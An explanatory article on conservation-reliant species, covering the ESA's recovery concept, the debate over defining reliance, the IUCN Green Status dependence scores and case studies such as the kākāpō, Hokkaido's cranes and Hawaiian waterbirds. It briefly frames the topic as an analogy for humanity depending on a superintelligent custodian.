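# Conservation-reliant species and permanent dependence on a custodian

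## What is a conservation-reliant species?

A conservation-reliant species is one whose threats people can manage but cannot remove, so it stays safe only while the management continues. Kirtland's warbler, a small North American songbird, is a standard example. It breeds in jack pine forest, which renews itself through fire. Because people now put out most wildfires there, land managers burn chosen stands every year, or disturb them in ways that imitate fire, to maintain the bird's nesting habitat. They have also controlled the brown-headed cowbird, which lays its eggs in warblers' nests at the expense of the warblers' own young. The species did well enough under this management that the US Fish and Wildlife Service took it off the federal list of species at risk in 2019. A year later, Scott, Van Horne and Wiens argued in *Dale Goble as a Builder of Bridges* that both kinds of work would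 still have to continue for the gains to last.

Writers on artificial intelligence use conservation-reliant species as an analogy for one possible human future. In that future, a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking) controls what people need to live, and humanity survives because the AI keeps choosing to look after it. The biology is useful here because conservationists have debated for two decades what this kind of dependence is and when a dependent species counts as safe.

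### The law that expected recovery

The term grew out of a difficulty with the Endangered Species Act (ESA), the 1973 US law that protects species at risk of extinction until they recover. One of two federal agencies, the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, NOAA Fisheries, lists a species as endangered or as threatened, the less severe category. The agency then writes a recovery plan for reducing the threats. The Act bans "take" of endangered species, which includes killing and harming them. It also forbids federal agencies to jeopardise listed species and gives the states federal money for conservation. A species has recovered when it no longer needs the Act's protection. The agency then delists it, and the main responsibility for it returns to the states.

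This path rested on the expectation that a recovered species could be left alone, which was true for some species. Peregrine falcon populations crashed because the pesticide DDT thinned the birds' eggshells. Conservationists bred falcons in captivity and released them, but *The Dilemma of Conservation Reliance* (Rodewald, 2016) points out that the birds needed this help only until the threat had abated and their numbers had recovered. The Aleutian cackling goose declined because people had introduced foxes to its nesting islands, and it recovered after people removed them. In both cases, people could permanently end the cause of the decline.

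Most listed species are not in that position. The most common threats in the United States are degraded habitat and invasive species, and both tend to persist. J. Michael Scott, a wildlife biologist at the University of Idaho, had worked with endangered birds in Hawaii and with the California condor, and had seen that their management had no end date. With Dale Goble, a law professor at the same university, he turned this experience into a concept that the law could use. In their 2005 paper, *Recovery of imperiled species under the Endangered Species Act*, Scott, Goble and colleagues counted 1,260 listed species in the US and its possessions. After three decades of the Act, 13 had recovered and left the list, and another 22 had improved from endangered to threatened. They suspected that few species would prove to be true "walk-away" species, which people could delist and stop managing.

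### The definition of 2005

Scott and colleagues called a species conservation-reliant if it can maintain a self-sustaining population in the wild only while people continue management that has been proven to work. They used "self-sustaining" narrowly, to mean that the population holds steady or grows without human help in breeding or dispersal, so a self-sustaining population can still depend on other kinds of management. Kirtland's warblers, for example, find mates, raise chicks and disperse on their own, but they need people to keep the forest young and the cowbirds out.

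The paper gives five criteria for deciding whether a species qualifies:

1. People know what threatens the species and can treat it.
2. The threats are pervasive and keep coming back, as nest parasites and non-native predators do.
3. Without continuing management, the threats would put the species at risk of extinction.
4. People have identified actions sufficient to counter the threats (prescribed fire, limits on grazing or public access, control of predators or parasites) and can carry them out.
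5. Governments, often together with private or tribal partners, are capable of doing the work for as long as it takes. The paper avoids the words "in perpetuity" here, because they are "a lightning rod".

Only the second and third of these are about the species and its surroundings. The rest are about whether the custodian, meaning whoever supplies the management, knows what to do and has the means to keep doing it. So whether a species is conservation-reliant depends partly on what people can do. A species with a threat nobody can treat falls outside the definition, however badly off it is. One example is the ʻakikiki, a Hawaiian forest bird that avian malaria is killing. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026), in *Inevitable fates?*, describe managing the disease as still extremely challenging. By 2024 perhaps four ʻakikiki remained outside captivity.

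The same paper of 2005 proposed that recovery is a continuum of human involvement, where the law had treated it as a line that a species either has or has not crossed. The stages run from full dependence to independence:

| Stage | Examples given in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Lives only in captivity | Guam kingfisher, loʻulu palm |
| Lives in the wild only because people release captive-bred young | California condor |
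| Needs continuous work to restore natural processes across a landscape | Salmon and other fishes of large rivers |
| Needs continuous work against a limiting factor | Robbins' cinquefoil, Hawaiian gallinule |
| Needs intervention from time to time | Kirtland's warbler |
| Holds its own under laws other than the ESA | American alligator, gray whale, brown pelican |
| Has adapted to surroundings that people have altered | Peregrine falcon, gray wolf |

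Scott and colleagues refused to call a species recovered at either of the first two stages, arguing that Congress wrote the Act to conserve ecosystems and that a population sustained by captivity and releases does nothing for that aim. At later stages, they thought, a species could count as recovered while still under care if there was "reasonable certainty" that the care would continue. Robbins' cinquefoil, a small plant, was threatened by trampling and collectors. The Fish and Wildlife Service delisted it after securing an agreement that required fencing and staff on site. Scott and colleagues wanted to make such contracts standard, under the name "recovery management agreements". On this view, two species with identical numbers and threats could differ in whether they have recovered if only one had a dependable custodian.

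Later evidence fits the idea of a continuum fairly well. Smith and colleagues reviewed every bird and mammal species known to have fallen below 50 wild individuals since 1950. A few that came back, such as the Rodrigues warbler and the Seychelles kestrel, did so with little continuing effort aimed at them. Conservationists still intensively manage many other "recovered" species by guarding them against poachers, running checks to keep rats off islands, or holding captive flocks in reserve.

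In 1994 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the global Red List of species at risk, introduced an older, overlapping category called "conservation dependent" for species under a continuing conservation programme that would become threatened within five years if the programme stopped. The IUCN dropped the category in 2001 and merged it into "near threatened", although Australian law still uses a version of it, and 13 animal species still had the old label in January 2026 because nobody had reassessed them. The IUCN considered how soon a species would become threatened without help, whereas Scott's group asked whether the threat would ever go away. A long-lived animal that would take thirty years to decline after its care ended could be conservation-reliant by the group's definition but fail the IUCN's five-year test.

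### How the boundary moved

Goble, Wiens and colleagues (2012) defined a species as conservation-reliant when people can manage the threats to it but cannot eliminate them. They divided reliance into two forms. Threat management is continuing action against whatever harms the species, such as predators, parasites or overgrown habitat. Population management is continuing action on the animals or plants themselves, such as feeding, moving or releasing them.

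The greater prairie chicken in Illinois shows why population management should be distinguished from threat management. The state had millions of these birds in the mid-nineteenth century and fewer than fifty at the low point in the 1990s. Managers brought in birds from neighbouring states between 1992 and 1998, numbers rose, and the case entered textbooks as a success of "genetic rescue", the repair of an inbred population with outside blood. In *Genetic rescue, the greater prairie chicken and the problem of conservation reliance*, Mussmann, Douglas and colleagues (2017) identified individual birds from the DNA in feathers shed on the display grounds between 2010 and 2013. They found about 79 birds on average, and the number was falling. The effective population size, a measure of how fast a population loses genetic variety, was only about 13, partly because a few dominant males do nearly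 all the breeding. In their reading, the imported birds raised numbers for a while but did not solve the underlying problem, which was that farmland had replaced the prairie. Because there was too little threat management, the birds again needed population management.

Smith and colleagues distinguished between kinds of action in much the same way and found that the two work best together. In their model, a bird species that received both had a 74% chance of recovering to at least 100 individuals, against 6% for one that received no recorded help. Because species did not receive help at random, the difference may partly reflect a preference for easier cases, though the researchers found no sign of this in the threats the species faced.

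Treating population management as a form of conservation reliance reversed an earlier position. In 2005 Scott and colleagues ruled out species that depend on releases of captive-reared animals, and they named the California condor, one of the birds that had given Scott the idea of conservation reliance. They also ruled out salmon that come from hatcheries or that people carry past dams by barge, though scheduled water releases from a dam would qualify because they change the habitat. By 2010 the list of qualifying actions included augmenting populations, and with this wider list Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010) classed 84% of the species listed under the Act as conservation-reliant. *The Conservation Spectrum*, a book chapter by Scott, Wiens and colleagues (2020), includes the Oregon silverspot butterfly and the Chatham Island black robin, which persist through continued releases or translocations,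 and even the Guam kingfisher, which then survived only in zoos.

### The objection to the wide term

Daniel Rohlf, of Lewis and Clark Law School, the biologist Carlos Carroll and their colleagues argue that "conservation-reliant", a term that covers nearly every listed species, can do harm if officials read it as permission to delist. For *Connectivity Conservation and Endangered Species Recovery* (2015), they searched the Fish and Wildlife Service's recovery and delisting documents and found five uses of the term. In four of them, the agency used it to justify delisting animals that people would still have to truck between populations.

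Trucking animals between populations matters because small, isolated populations lose genetic variety. A common rule of thumb is that each population needs at least one newcomer per generation that breeds there. Usually only the dominant pair in a gray wolf pack breeds, so many wolves must arrive for one to breed. If roads, ranches or hunters stop animals from making the journey, managers can either make the land between populations safer or catch some animals and drive them across.

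In 2007 the Service moved to delist the grizzly bears of Yellowstone. It called them conservation-reliant and planned to bring in bears by truck if the population failed to reconnect with those to the north. A court struck down the decision on other grounds, but remarked that concerns about long-term genetic diversity did not by themselves require continued listing. For wolves in the northern Rocky Mountains, the Service first defended human intervention as accepted practice, citing the 2005 paper. After critical comments, it said instead that these wolves would seldom or never need such help and would not be conservation-reliant. The wolverine lives in the same mountains and can also travel hundreds of kilometres, but the Service treated its loss of natural connections as a main reason to list it, even though it had been willing to delist grizzlies that might have to be moved by truck.

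The 2005 definition is part of the problem. It allows occasional translocation to maintain genetic diversity but not frequent translocation to get animals past barriers that people have built. Trucking a bear into Yellowstone once a decade is occasional, but it is done because of such barriers, so an agency that wanted to delist the bears could pick the wording that suited it.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that such a delisting leaves a weaker population. A population that needs repeated intensive help is, almost by definition, less able to withstand a shock than one that doesn't. Animals that can move through the wider landscape on their own are also better able to adapt to a changing climate.

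Their most useful contribution is an account of why threats persist. Sometimes society leaves a threat in place because removing it would cost too much. Engineers could remove or alter the dams that block Pacific salmon on the Columbia River, but the economic and legal obstacles are enormous. Other threats persist because they aren't pressing yet, such as a slow genetic decline that will harm a later generation of bears. For still others, nobody knows a permanent remedy at any price. Cheatgrass, an invasive grass, has replaced sagebrush over large parts of the American West. It brings more frequent fires, which keep the sagebrush from growing back, and the animals that depend on sagebrush can no longer spread.

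Only the last of these is a technical limit. In the other two cases, people could remove the threat but have decided not to, at least for now. The phrase "cannot be eliminated" in the 2012 definition obscures this difference, even for Kirtland's warbler. Rodewald writes that "we have chosen" to make the warbler conservation-reliant. She notes that the jack pine forest, and the warbler with it, might sustain itself if people protected enough land to let wildfires burn freely. That would be expensive and unpopular, so they protect smaller areas and set controlled fires there.

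### Restraint and provision

Carroll and colleagues would reserve the term for species that cannot persist in the wild without direct and continuing human manipulation of the animals or their environment. Their test is to imagine that people vanished from the landscape. Gray wolves would thrive, but the black-footed ferret, a prairie predator exposed to a plague that people introduced, would have little hope of surviving.

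The wolf needs people to refrain from shooting it and destroying its habitat, while the ferret needs them to keep supplying something it cannot get for itself, in this case protection from a disease. The first need is for restraint and the second is for provision. Rodewald says that all species depend to some degree on human willingness to conserve their habitats, and asks whether all are therefore conservation-reliant. If needing restraint were enough, they all would be, and the term would not distinguish any species from the rest. This is a good reason to treat the two needs separately.

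Provision and restraint also fail in different ways. When provision stops, the dependent is harmed even if nobody does anything more, whereas a lapse in restraint harms it only if somebody then acts against it. If the custodian disappeared, the wolf would gain and the ferret would probably die out. It therefore matters a great deal whether a humanity in the care of a superintelligence would need provision or restraint.

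Species that need only restraint from people still depend on decisions that the custodian can reverse, so they are not necessarily more secure than species that need active care. In July 2026 the US government narrowed what counts as "harm" under the ESA (Associated Press, *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife*, 2026). The old definition had included serious damage to habitat, according to *Trump Administration Kills Protections for Endangered Wildlife Habitat* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that opposes the change. Later that month the Interior Department cancelled a rule that had automatically protected species listed as threatened (ABC News, *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions*, 2026). Together, these changes removed some of the legal protection for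 species that need only to be left alone.

Much of the help people give these species makes up for harm that people are still causing and could stop. People barge young salmon around dams that people built and still operate. They burn the warbler's forest because they suppress the natural fires that would otherwise burn it. Carroll and colleagues accept that fire-dependent species are borderline cases under their definition. The Karner blue, a butterfly of fire-maintained habitat, will need prescribed burning for as long as its reserves are too small for natural fires, but it could survive without people's help in a large enough reserve. The ferret's case is different because people can't remove the plague.

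### The reply

Scott and colleagues, who favour the wider term, conceded part of the objection in a 2020 essay. They agree that the early work tied the concept too closely to the ESA and so confused a species' biological condition with its legal status. They now treat conservation reliance as a biological condition only. Kirtland's warbler, for example, was conservation-reliant while it was listed and remained so after it was delisted in 2019. On this reading, conservation reliance gives an agency no reason to delist a species, and the Service misused the term in the case of grizzlies.

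Goble and colleagues continue to argue that a species that still needs care may benefit from delisting once there are sufficient assurances that its management will continue, because more federal, state, tribal and private parties can then take part. Mussmann and colleagues lend this some support. They suggest federal listing as one way to help the Illinois prairie chicken, but warn that private landowners may resent the restrictions that come with it, and that this resentment could hinder the management the bird needs.

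Separating biology from law answers the objection that the concept itself permits early delisting, but it answers the objection to the word "cannot" less fully. The 2012 wording puts a salmon run behind a dam in the same class as a ferret colony exposed to plague, although people could remove the threat to the salmon if they were willing to pay for it, and nobody yet knows how to rid the prairie of plague. The broad term is still better for counting the species that need continuing care. Determining whether a particular species has to stay dependent also requires asking why its threat persists, which is sometimes because the custodian prefers to leave it in place.

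## How many species depend on continuing management, and how is it measured?

The best-known estimate is from Scott and colleagues (2010), who classed 84% of species listed under the Endangered Species Act as conservation-reliant. They reviewed all the federal recovery plans for species that would still need species-specific management after meeting their plan's population goals. *Conservation-Reliant Species* (Goble, Wiens and colleagues, 2012) notes that the percentage applies only to listed species with a recovery plan.

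A species counted as conservation-reliant if it needed any of several kinds of continuing action. Carroll and colleagues list five: controlling other species, controlling pollutants, managing habitat, limiting exploitation or human access, and augmenting the population. They object to grouping these together because the actions have different implications for whether a population is self-sustaining. They consider a population self-sustaining if it thrives under rules against pollution or overexploitation, because Congress expected the Endangered Species Act to bring in such rules.

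The 84% includes species that need only restraint, such as a hunting ban or a limit on pesticides, as well as species that need provision. Excluding the first group would lower the figure by an amount that depends on how many plans require only restraint. Habitat work is hard to classify because it can involve restraint, such as keeping loggers out of a forest, or provision, such as burning the forest on a schedule. A wider definition would raise the figure, and Carroll and colleagues interpret the 2012 definition as covering all listed species.

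The count also doesn't measure how much management each species needs. A plant that needs a fence mended counts the same as a bird that would disappear without yearly releases.

Extending the 84% figure to unlisted species is guesswork, though the numbers could be large. *Species Recovery in the United States* (Evans, Che-Castaldo and colleagues, 2016) reports that 1,511 US species were listed at the end of 2013, more than half of them plants and lichens. Evans and colleagues think at least ten times as many probably qualify for listing. If 84% of those were also conservation-reliant, the United States alone would have more than 12,000 such species. But the paper also reports that the Act covers about 20% of the species considered imperilled by NatureServe, a non-profit organisation that ranks US wildlife by extinction risk, which suggests a multiple nearer five. The 84% can't be checked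 for unlisted species either, because they have no recovery plans. Scott and colleagues say that if the listed species are representative, the work ahead will overwhelm conservation managers.

### How a Green Score is built

In 2021, the IUCN launched the Green Status of Species, a method that measures how much a species depends on continuing management. It publishes the results alongside the Red List. An assessment starts with the species' Green Score, which runs from 0% (extinct, or extinct in the wild) to 100% (fully recovered). Young, Akçakaya and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating past and future contributions of conservation programs to species recovery*, use the California condor to illustrate the first steps of an assessment.

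1. Assessors work out the species' indigenous range, meaning where it lived before people had a major impact on it. The condor's covered western North America from Washington state to Baja California.
2. They divide the range into "spatial units", areas of similar importance for conservation. The condor has five, which follow its subpopulations.
3. They decide which of four states the species is in within each unit. It may be absent (0 points), present (1), viable (2) or functional (3). Viable means that it does not face a threat of extinction there. Functional means that it also plays its normal part in the ecosystem.
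4. They add up the points and divide by the most the species could have had:

Green Score = (total points across all units) ÷ (3 × number of units) × 100

If a species has five units and is absent from two, present in two and viable in one, it has 4 points out of a possible 15, a Green Score of 27%. If managers made it viable in one of the units where it is only present, the score would rise to 33%. On this scale, a species with a single unit can only score 0, 33, 67 or 100%, but assessors can also use a finer scale with ten values for each unit.

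Full recovery is a very demanding standard because it requires a species to be functional everywhere it used to live. The IUCN does not expect most species to meet it. A species that has lost most of its range can therefore have a low score even if it is quite secure in what remains.

To find out what conservation contributes, assessors also score the species as it would be today if nobody had ever helped it, and as it would be in several possible futures. Each of the four measures of conservation's effect is the difference between one of these scores and the species' current score.

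| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Conservation legacy | Today's score minus the score it would have today without any past conservation |
| Conservation dependence | Today's score minus its expected score in ten years if all conservation stopped now |
| Conservation gain | Its expected score in ten years if current and planned work goes ahead, minus today's score |
| Recovery potential | The best score it could plausibly reach within 100 years, minus today's score |

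A species' dependence cannot exceed its current score, because the score cannot fall below zero. To reach the maximum of 100 points, a species would have to be fully recovered now but go extinct within ten years without continued care. A species that scores 8% today has a dependence of at most 8 points, even if it would go extinct without that care. Dependence therefore also counts as "high" when the expected loss is large relative to the current score, or when continued care prevents extinction in the wild.

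### The example of 165 species

Akçakaya, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *A global indicator of species recovery*, averaged the scores of 165 species to show how the method could track recovery worldwide. The average Green Score in 2020 was 45%, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 55%. The assessors expected it to reach 57% by 2030 if conservation went ahead as planned, an average conservation gain of 12 points. They expected it to drop to 26% if all conservation stopped, an average dependence of 19 points.

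A loss of 19 points would be more than two-fifths of these species' average score in 2020. It would also equal the whole decline since 1950, when the average was an estimated 64%, so the assessors expected a decade without conservation to do about as much damage as the previous seventy years had done with it. They estimated that the 2020 average would have been 30% if nobody had ever acted, which means past work had added 15 points. A decade after conservation stopped, the average would be slightly below that 30%, so much of what conservation has saved can be lost quickly once it ends.

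These figures are not an estimate for the world's species. The assessors chose which species to assess, and Akçakaya and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration. The scores came from an earlier trial of the method by Grace, Akçakaya and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a global standard for quantifying species recovery and assessing conservation impact*. Two-thirds of the species in that trial were listed as threatened on the Red List, so it probably included far more cases of urgent care than a random sample would. Assessors were also asked to forecast over ten years or three generations, whichever was longer, so the forecasts labelled 2030 may describe a later date for long-lived animals and trees.

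### Safe and dependent at once

Grace and colleagues found no sign in the trial that species closer to extinction depend more on care. More than 200 volunteers assessed 181 species, subspecies and regional populations. Average dependence differed across the Red List categories, from "least concern" to "critically endangered", by no more than chance would produce (p = 0.54). Conservation legacy and gain did not vary with extinction risk either, but recovery potential tended to be greater for species at higher risk.

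With so few species in some categories, the trial could have missed a modest relationship. The cap on dependence may also hide one, because the most endangered species tend to have low scores and so few points to lose. The central result doesn't depend on a statistical test. About 61% of the species had positive dependence, and 37% were in the "high" class. For 39 of them, assessors thought extinction could follow within three generations if conservation stopped. Those 39 had Green Scores from 6% to 67%, so some were in fairly good condition.

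The Red List and the measure of dependence can differ this much because a Red List category reflects a species' extinction risk with its current rangers, fences and traps in place, while conservation dependence is a forecast of what would happen without them. Suppose a bird lives on one island and wardens keep the rats off. Its numbers are high and steady and it fills its old role in the forest, so its extinction risk is low and its Green Score is 100%. If rats would wipe it out within ten years of the wardens' leaving, its dependence is also 100 points. A measure of extinction risk alone would not distinguish this bird from one on an island that rats cannot reach.

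This difference led to an argument over the giant panda. In 2016 the IUCN moved it from "endangered" to "vulnerable", and some conservationists feared that people would see this as a simple success even though the panda still depended heavily on care. Grace and colleagues suggest that publishing a dependence score next to the Red List category could settle such disputes, since a species' risk can fall while its dependence stays high.

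### Weaknesses of the forecast

Dependence is measured against a future without conservation, which nobody can observe. Managers could stop caring for some populations and compare them with the rest, but Young and colleagues explain that suitable comparison sites are scarce and that withholding help from a population that may die out raises ethical problems. Assessors instead combine expert opinion with population trends, models and evidence from similar species. Their estimates in the trial were sometimes quite uncertain. Of the 39 species that might have gone extinct if conservation had stopped, only seven had extinction as the outcome across the whole range of estimates.

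The four states are also coarse. "Present" covers everything from a handful of animals to a population just short of viable, so care can help a species substantially without changing its state. Grace and colleagues found 41 species that had a conservation legacy of zero despite conservation work. In 39% of these cases, one reason was that the work had helped, but too little to change the species' state in any unit. In 46%, one reason was that the work had reached only a small part of the population. A species can likewise score zero for dependence even when care matters locally.

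Ten years can be too short to reveal dependence in long-lived species such as tortoises and trees. If people stopped protecting a tortoise's nests, every hatchling might die for a decade while the adults lived on, and the species could look much the same at the end. The trial's original rule of ten years or three generations would have detected more of these delayed declines. Grace and colleagues replaced it with ten years for every species, partly because that fits the schedules of planners and donors, who want to know soon whether their money has done any good.

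Genetic damage develops even more slowly. Van Oosterhout, Speak and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic erosion in the assessment of species' extinction risk and recovery potential*, simulated populations of 10,000 breeding animals that crashed to 500, 50 or 10 and then recovered. Genetic diversity kept falling for several generations after the numbers recovered, a delay that geneticists call "drift debt". Green Status assessments may therefore overestimate how far a species has recovered. Van Oosterhout and colleagues add that feeding wild animals or breeding them in captivity can make the damage worse by relaxing natural selection. If so, some care could leave a species needing more care later, and a ten-year forecast probably wouldn't show this.

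Using today's score as the baseline causes a further problem. Suppose a species is at 50% and its climate is getting worse, so that in ten years it will fall to 40% with care and 20% without it. Its dependence is 30 points, although it would lose 10 of those even with care. Its conservation gain is minus 10, which makes conservation look harmful. Ten species in the trial had a negative gain and two had a negative dependence, but Grace and colleagues concluded that conservation was helping all of them. Assessors may now measure from the path they expect the species to follow. Another solution is to add gain and dependence together, which removes today's score from the calculation and leaves the difference between the two futures. That difference is 20 points for the imaginary species and 31 for the 165 real ones.

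Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not show whether a species needs people to leave it alone or to provide for it, because "all conservation" includes hunting bans and nature reserves as well as feeding and captive breeding. Two species with the same score may therefore need very different things from their custodians.

### Dependence on a single custodian

Young and colleagues adapted the method to estimate how much of a species' recovery comes from one programme. They compared the species' actual score with the score it would have without that programme but with everyone else's work. Seven of the 16 programmes had made a detectable difference by this test. Those seven had been running for an average of 26 years, compared with 12 for the rest.

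Telfair's skink, a lizard, is the clearest case of reliance on one custodian. A programme to restore Round Island has run for 48 years and is the only one that covers the skink's remaining range, so it is credited with all of the species' conservation legacy. The Bolson tortoise depends on a protected area and legal protection as well as its dedicated programmes, so the expected effects of two of those programmes added up to less than the effect of all conservation. The condor's two programmes had contributed to the same recoveries, so their past effects added up to more than the total. These figures came from preliminary assessments, and the method is designed for a programme's own partners to use, which gives them some reason to overstate how much worse the species would have fared without them.

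### The count worldwide

Too few species have a Green Status assessment for anyone to say what share of the world's wildlife depends on care. The IUCN task force in charge of the method reported 115 published assessments in its report for 2024 and early 2025, with about 300 more in draft or under review. Its target was 5,000 by 2025. Young and colleagues give 2030 as the deadline for 5,000, and Akçakaya and colleagues give a 2030 target of 7,000. They propose assessing a random sample of species within each region, which would make a global average possible for the first time.

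Until then, the available global figures measure something close to dependence. Young and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of threatened species need action aimed specifically at them to recover, but some of these species might manage without help afterwards. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* (2025) counts the species that already get help. Of 67,217 animal species in groups that the Red List covers fully, 52% had at least one documented conservation action in place, as did 59% of the threatened ones.

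That left 5,193 threatened species with no documented action. Most were freshwater fish, amphibians or reptiles, and 1,324 were critically endangered. If nobody is actually helping such a species, its true conservation dependence is zero, however close it is to extinction, because there is no care to withdraw.

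## What does the management consist of, and can it ever end?

The care behind these scores is mostly repetitive physical work, such as clearing weeds, resetting traps, putting out food and moving eggs. How long it must continue depends on whether anyone can remove the threat that makes it necessary, and sometimes on how the care affects the animals.

### Weeds, predators and water in Hawaii

Hawaii has five endangered waterbirds that live nowhere else, among them a coot, a stilt and a gallinule. Weeds grow there all year and, if left alone, fill in the open water and mudflats that the birds use. Introduced cats, rats, mongooses and dogs eat eggs, chicks and adults. People have also changed how water flows through the wetlands. Managers poison, cut, flood or burn the weeds. They ring the wetlands with fences, traps and poison bait, and use dikes and pumps to imitate the natural rise and fall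 of the water. They generally believe that the birds need all three kinds of work.

In *Managing Conservation Reliant Species* (2013), Underwood, Silbernagle and colleagues used bird counts from 1986 to 2007 to look for the effect of this work. They compared six national wildlife refuges, which include some of the state's most actively managed wetlands, with all the other surveyed wetlands.

| Species | Yearly change on the refuges | Yearly change elsewhere | Share of the state's birds on the refuges |
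|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaiian coot | −0.6% | +0.8% | 36% |
| Hawaiian stilt | +3.1% | +1.3% | 42% |
| Hawaiian gallinule | +5.5% | +7.8% | 34% |

The coot population changed too little to be distinguished from a stable one. The stilt and gallinule populations grew, and the gallinule's statewide rate of 6.9% a year would quadruple a population in about two decades. All three species are concentrated in the refuges, where care is most intensive, although the refuges contain only 15% of the state's coastal wetland.

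But the coot and the gallinule did better away from the refuges, which is not what we would expect if the care drives growth. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the refuges had filled up and were sending young birds elsewhere, and that other landowners had begun managing their own wetlands during the same years. They add that occasional checks at wetlands with little or no management found almost no successful breeding, even where surveyors counted hundreds of birds. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the comparison can't measure the effect of the care, because the sites outside the refuges include both managed and unmanaged wetlands. All four researchers also worked for the agency that runs the refuges.

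Kawainui Marsh, on Oahu, is more direct evidence, though it is only one site. Hundreds of waterbirds once used its 400 hectares. Invasive plants and silt then filled it until it had room for only a handful. The state and the US Army Corps of Engineers began restoring part of it in 2012.

The federal recovery plan calls for active management of another 1,000 to 2,000 hectares, at a cost of at least $2 million to $3 million a year. The work is also likely to grow as the sea rises. Forecasts for Hawaii by 2100 range from 20 to 190 centimetres, and the rise would drown some of these wetlands and make others too salty for the gallinule. Managers would then have to restore or build wetlands on higher ground to keep as much habitat as they have now.

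### Feeding and nest care for the kākāpō

The kākāpō is a flightless, nocturnal parrot that once lived across New Zealand. Hunting, habitat loss and introduced predators nearly wiped it out, and in the 1980s conservationists moved the remaining birds to predator-free islands. By 1995 there were 51, 20 of them female. Even in safety, kākāpō breed slowly because they nest only when rimu trees fruit heavily, every two to four years, and about 40% of their eggs look infertile.

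Staff therefore intervene at almost every stage of breeding. Each bird wears a radio transmitter that shows staff when it mates and, if it is female, when it nests. According to the Department of Conservation's *Kākāpō breeding season 2026* (2025), staff start giving some birds extra food around October, then camp near the nests from January to watch over eggs and chicks. Digby, Eason and colleagues (2023) report in *Hidden impacts of conservation management on fertility of the critically endangered kākāpō* that from 1997 to 2019 staff moved 73% of all eggs to incubators and gave the mothers dummy eggs to sit on. They put the eggs or chicks back around hatching time, often in another female's nest. Of the chicks that hatched between 1981 and 2019, staff hand-reared 52% for ten days or more.

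Bolger (2021), in *Millions being spent to protect endangered species*, put the cost of the kākāpō programme at NZ$800,000 to NZ$1.3 million a year, depending on how many birds breed. That was roughly NZ$4,000 to NZ$6,400 a year for each of the 204 kākāpō then alive. Outside partners and donors cover all of the programme's operating costs. One of them, the electricity company Meridian Energy, renewed its support for three years in March 2026 (Department of Conservation, *DOC and Meridian Energy celebrate 10-years of powering Kākāpō Recovery*, 2026).

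Females given extra food are more likely to nest and to rear chicks successfully, and they lay more eggs, though there is no evidence that feeding makes the eggs more fertile. The effect of the whole programme is harder to isolate because nobody has left a comparable group of kākāpō without any care, but the population has grown more than sixfold. It stood at 236 when the latest breeding season began (1News, *Kākāpō breeding season takes flight after four-year lay-off*, 2026) and reached 325 on 1 September 2026, after a record 90 chicks had survived to 150 days (Department of Conservation, *Kākāpō population reaches new milestone*, 2026).

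### Winter corn for Japan's cranes

Red-crowned cranes were once plentiful in Japan. Hunters shot them in the late nineteenth century, and farming and construction then destroyed much of their wetland. A winter survey in 1952 found 33, all on the northern island of Hokkaido. Farmers and schoolchildren there began scattering corn on the snow, and the government has paid for feeding since 1984. The cranes still nest in the marshes each summer and gather near the villages in winter to eat.

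By January 2025 the official winter count had reached 1,927, and on 17 March 2026 Japan moved the crane from "threatened" to "near-threatened" on its national list, as *Japan's Red-Crowned Crane No Longer a Threatened Species* (2026) reports. The corn probably accounts for much of the recovery, but the government also banned hunting and restricted building in the breeding areas, and nobody has separated the effects.

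The red-crowned crane is another species that is both safe and dependent. Rich and Hida (2022), in *These revered cranes escaped extinction. Can they survive without humans?*, report that some ornithologists doubted an earlier improvement in the crane's global status because the Japanese birds relied almost entirely on people for food. Japan's Ministry of the Environment estimates in its overview of the species, *タンチョウの概要* (2025), that nearly 90% of the cranes still crowd into feeding stations in one district, Kushiro, each winter. Officials fear that a disease such as bird flu could sharply reduce the population there.

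In October 2025 the H5N1 strain of bird flu was found in red-crowned cranes at three places in Hokkaido, including the feeding village of Tsurui, according to Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries' *令和７年度 国内における高病原性及び低病原性鳥インフルエンザ発生状況* (2026). The same list includes hawks, swans and ducks from across the country, so it doesn't show that feeding caused the infections. But feeding did create a risk by crowding the cranes together, and that risk has led to more care. When Rich and Hida visited, the local zoo and sanctuaries were keeping about 35 rescued cranes in captivity in case they ever had to breed replacements.

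### Releases and medicine for the condor

California condors need people to release captive-bred young and provide medical treatment. Lead is one reason the wild birds have struggled to replace themselves. Condors scavenge, and they can swallow bullet fragments when they feed on shot animals. Staff recapture wild condors, test their blood, and give the poisoned ones drugs that bind the lead so the body can excrete it, but a treated bird can be poisoned again at its next meal.

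In an interview for Swissinfo's *New ‘green status’ launched to help endangered species*, Molly Grace, who led the trial of the Green Status method, said that the condor could get almost 75% of the way to full recovery if conservation continued. Unlike the Hawaiian weeds, lead poisoning has a known remedy, because hunters can use copper bullets. The condor's need for treatment is more like the dammed salmon's than the plague-threatened ferret's, since people could remove the threat if enough of them agreed to.

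### Removing the cause

Dependence has ended most cleanly where people eliminated the threat. Once they had cleared foxes from the islands where the Aleutian goose nests, the goose needed no more special care. It still needed protection from hunting, but Scott and colleagues note that the ordinary law on migratory birds and the states' hunting rules were enough for that.

Since the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, peregrine falcons have recovered and moved into cities from San Diego to New York, where they nest on bridges and buildings and eat pigeons and starlings.

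The two threats, foxes on remote Aleutian islands and DDT, each had a single identifiable source. Neither could return unless people brought it back, because foxes cannot swim to the islands and DDT is only made deliberately.

Hawaii's waterbirds face several threats at once, and most of these recur. The weeds grow back, and the predators breed on large islands where people also live and keep cats and dogs. Underwood and colleagues expect that the birds' fate will always depend on how much habitat people manage for them.

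The kākāpō is somewhere in between. Its refuges are already free of predators, but they are small. Department staff believe the three breeding islands are nearly full, and one sign is that males are fighting more, sometimes to the death. Staff have looked for other homes with mixed results. They ended a 12-year trial on Hauturu, a northern island, in 2023. Three males are living in a fenced mainland sanctuary, and in 2025 staff inspected a mainland area in South Westland where another project has been removing predators.

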